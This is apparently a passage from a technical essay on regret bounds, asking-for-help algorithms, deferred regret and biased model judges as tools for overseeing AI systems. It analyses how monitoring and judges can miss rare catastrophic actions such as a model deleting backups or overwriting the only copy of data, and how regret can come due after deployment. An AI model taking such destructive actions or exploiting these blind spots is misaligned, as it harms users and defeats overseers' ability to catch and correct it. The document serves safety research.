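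The bound counts each deletion as a loss of 1. If one deletion does as much harm as 100,000 poor answers, a total regret of 55 allows as much harm as 5.5 million poor answers in a run of a million. This breaks the low-stakes condition. Monitoring the average loss would hardly help. Until the first deletion, the learner has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting backups on each answer, so a random sample of 10,000 answers has roughly a 10% chance of containing a deletion.

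The best defence is for the learner to hold back its output whenever disagreement among the candidates raises S from 1 to 2, and ask the overseer to review it. That takes about 100 reviews in a million rounds. But it requires candidates that normally agree exactly, which is unrealistic for long sampled answers. It also misses a candidate that deletes backups with a probability of 1/10,000 on every prompt, and any deviation that all the candidates share, because neither produces an unusual round to review.

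### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) replaces the sum of losses with a product of payoffs, to account for irreparable errors. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. If an agent has a 99.99% chance in each of 10,000 rounds, its average shortfall is only 0.0001, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is 37%. The total regret, not only the average, therefore has to go to zero as the run gets longer.

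The agent never observes these payoffs, since nobody sees the probability of an accident. It can instead ask a mentor to show what they would do with the current input, and may then reuse that action for similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that this lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, which they call local generalisation. In their example, if a doctor says it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot.

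Plaut and colleagues prove that under these assumptions alone, any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible inputs into sections, each with its own correct action. There are more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. They roughly estimate that with L = 1, an agent that asks 10,000 questions in a million rounds has about a 29% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

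A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The algorithm runs Hedge, the full-information method behind EXP4, on a list of policies and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every stored example in which the mentor took the action Hedge proposes. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance rule keeps each mistake small.

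When n coordinates describe an input, regret over T rounds is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The next table shows these rates for a million rounds, without constants and logarithms.

| Coordinates | Share of rounds with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.93 |

The method in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) asks the mentor fewer questions. With ten coordinates, the share of prompts on which it asks for help falls from 72% to 53%, with about the same regret. But with the hundreds of coordinates in a typical text embedding, the mentor would have to answer nearly every prompt. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor's performance, so it doesn't cover dangers the mentor overlooks.

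An agent without a mentor could decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies this option and shows that any algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. A cautious algorithm does better when inputs come from a fixed distribution, but its regret bound also depends exponentially on the number of coordinates.

### Regret that comes due after deployment

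A regret bound limits the total regret over a run but doesn't determine when it occurs. In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai asked whether a developer could use up the permitted regret during training, so that little would be left for deployment. Christiano thought this was extremely infeasible because the developer would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

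Dai then pointed out that if a model's regret so far is 1,000 below the provable limit, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. Christiano agreed, but said he only wanted a lower limit on average performance, and that getting past 1,000 failures takes 1,001 attempts, probably a tiny fraction of all training.

Dai mainly worried that the system might incur the remaining regret after deployment, when questions change and human feedback is very slow compared with the speed of the AI system. The developer would then have to either wait and fall behind competitors, or continue without enough feedback. Christiano agreed that this can happen and said it is true of any machine learning system. He hoped to break tasks down until people only had to judge very simple questions, or none at all. A model that had learned those might then handle any distribution of tasks.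 He thought the chance of achieving this was more than 50%, if his amplification plan worked at all.

This answer relies on a particular training scheme, not on the regret bound, which applies only while feedback continues. Christiano had said earlier in the exchange that a model deployed after training could do arbitrarily badly until the developer gave it corrective data, which usually comes too late to prevent a catastrophic failure.

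Deferred regret accumulates more slowly when the candidates are similar. The learner can incur 1,000 units of regret in 1,000 answers if the candidates disagree completely, but that takes at least 100,000 answers if their total variation distance never exceeds 0.01. This gives the developer more time to react. But candidates that agree on training prompts may disagree on new ones. If they agreed exactly throughout training, their weights are still equal at deployment, and the learner has to learn from scratch which candidate is better.

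The comparison with a single best candidate can also hide a decline. Suppose candidate A's loss per answer is 0.1 lower than candidate B's for 100,000 training answers and 0.1 higher after deployment. A learner that follows A throughout has zero regret after another 100,000 answers, because the two candidates' total losses are then equal. Yet users would have been better off with B from the start of deployment. Resetting the weights at deployment gives a separate bound for that period but discards what the learner had learned.

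### Candidates that react to what happened

The bound compares the learner with the advice that candidates actually gave, even if the learner's own choices influenced that advice. McMahan and Streeter allow a candidate to depend on earlier prompts, because those would have been the same whatever the learner did. But if a candidate depends on earlier outputs, they note, the learner faces a reinforcement learning problem whose state is the entire history of its actions.

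In multi-step tasks, an action usually affects the losses in later rounds, and measured regret can miss this effect. Suppose a coding agent has a task with 1,000 steps, each counted as a round, and candidates A and B disagree only on the first step. B overwrites the only copy of the data, after which every possible step has a loss of 1. A would have kept the data and finished with no loss. If the learner follows B at the first step, both candidates have a loss of 1 in each of the other 999 rounds. The learner's measured regret is therefore at most 1, although following A throughout would have avoided a loss of about 1,000.

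Plaut and colleagues criticise regret measures that compare an agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent reached. In a follow-up paper, they run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. Under the mentor assumptions above, they prove that the average gap goes to zero while the agent asks for help less and less often, even if some actions are irreversible.

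Another solution is to treat the whole task as one output. The learner picks a candidate at the start, follows it to the end and gets one loss. Eldowa and colleagues describe earlier work in which this output is the full sequence of states and actions. EXP4 doesn't need to know how the environment responds to each action, because those probabilities are the same for every candidate and cancel in the loss estimate. This fixes the comparison within a task if one task doesn't affect the next. But long sequences increase disagreement, as long answers do, so the capacity may be close to its maximum.

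Candidates that are still in training are affected by the learner's earlier choices, even when the tasks are separate. A checkpoint that the developer updates on judged answers trains on whatever answers the learner produced. If the learner gives it a weight of 1%, nearly all its training data comes from other candidates. It might have become the best model if it had trained on its own answers, but the bound compares the learner only with the weaker model it became.

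McMahan and Streeter reply that shared experience may also help, since a candidate can learn from answers it would never have tried. They consider the bandit approach reasonable when such help is likely and extreme cases are unlikely. The problem mostly disappears when the models are frozen and the users are unrelated, but it still arises within a conversation, where each question depends on the previous answer.

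### Errors in the overseer's judgement

All of this assumes that the recorded loss is the true one. Random errors that average out to zero do no lasting damage, because the learner's estimates are already noisy and the expected totals stay the same. Systematic errors are different. If an answer's recorded loss is its true loss plus some error, then

true regret = recorded regret + (best candidate's average error − learner's average error).

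The bandit bounds limit only the recorded regret. The term in brackets doesn't shrink with more judgements.

An experiment by Goel and colleagues shows how large it can be. They had nine language models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. They also gave the tested models the same questions in multiple-choice form to check their accuracy. The judge in this example is Qwen2.5-72B.

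| Tested model | Right according to the judge | Right on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67% | 51% |

A learner that used this judge would settle on Qwen2.5-7B, which is the wrong model if we take the multiple-choice results as the truth. The learner's recorded regret per answer would go to zero, but its true regret would stay at 0.10. More judgements would only increase its confidence in that model.

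All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after controls for accuracy. Part of the reason, Kim and colleagues explain, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Judges in their study therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Agreement among the candidates protects their ranking from this error, because similar candidates benefit from the judge's mistakes to a similar extent, which makes the term in brackets small. But the recorded level of loss is still wrong. If every candidate behaved exactly like Qwen2.5-7B, regret would be zero on either measure, and the judge would still record a loss of 0.29 where the true loss was 0.59. The average recorded loss can reveal a fault that all candidates share, but not when the judge has the same fault.

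Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against known answers. This can take fairly little work. If the judge is wrong about one answer in ten, checking 1,000 random answers gives an estimate of its average error with a standard error of about 0.01. But someone has to know which answers are right, and overseers use model judges largely because people find that increasingly hard to tell.
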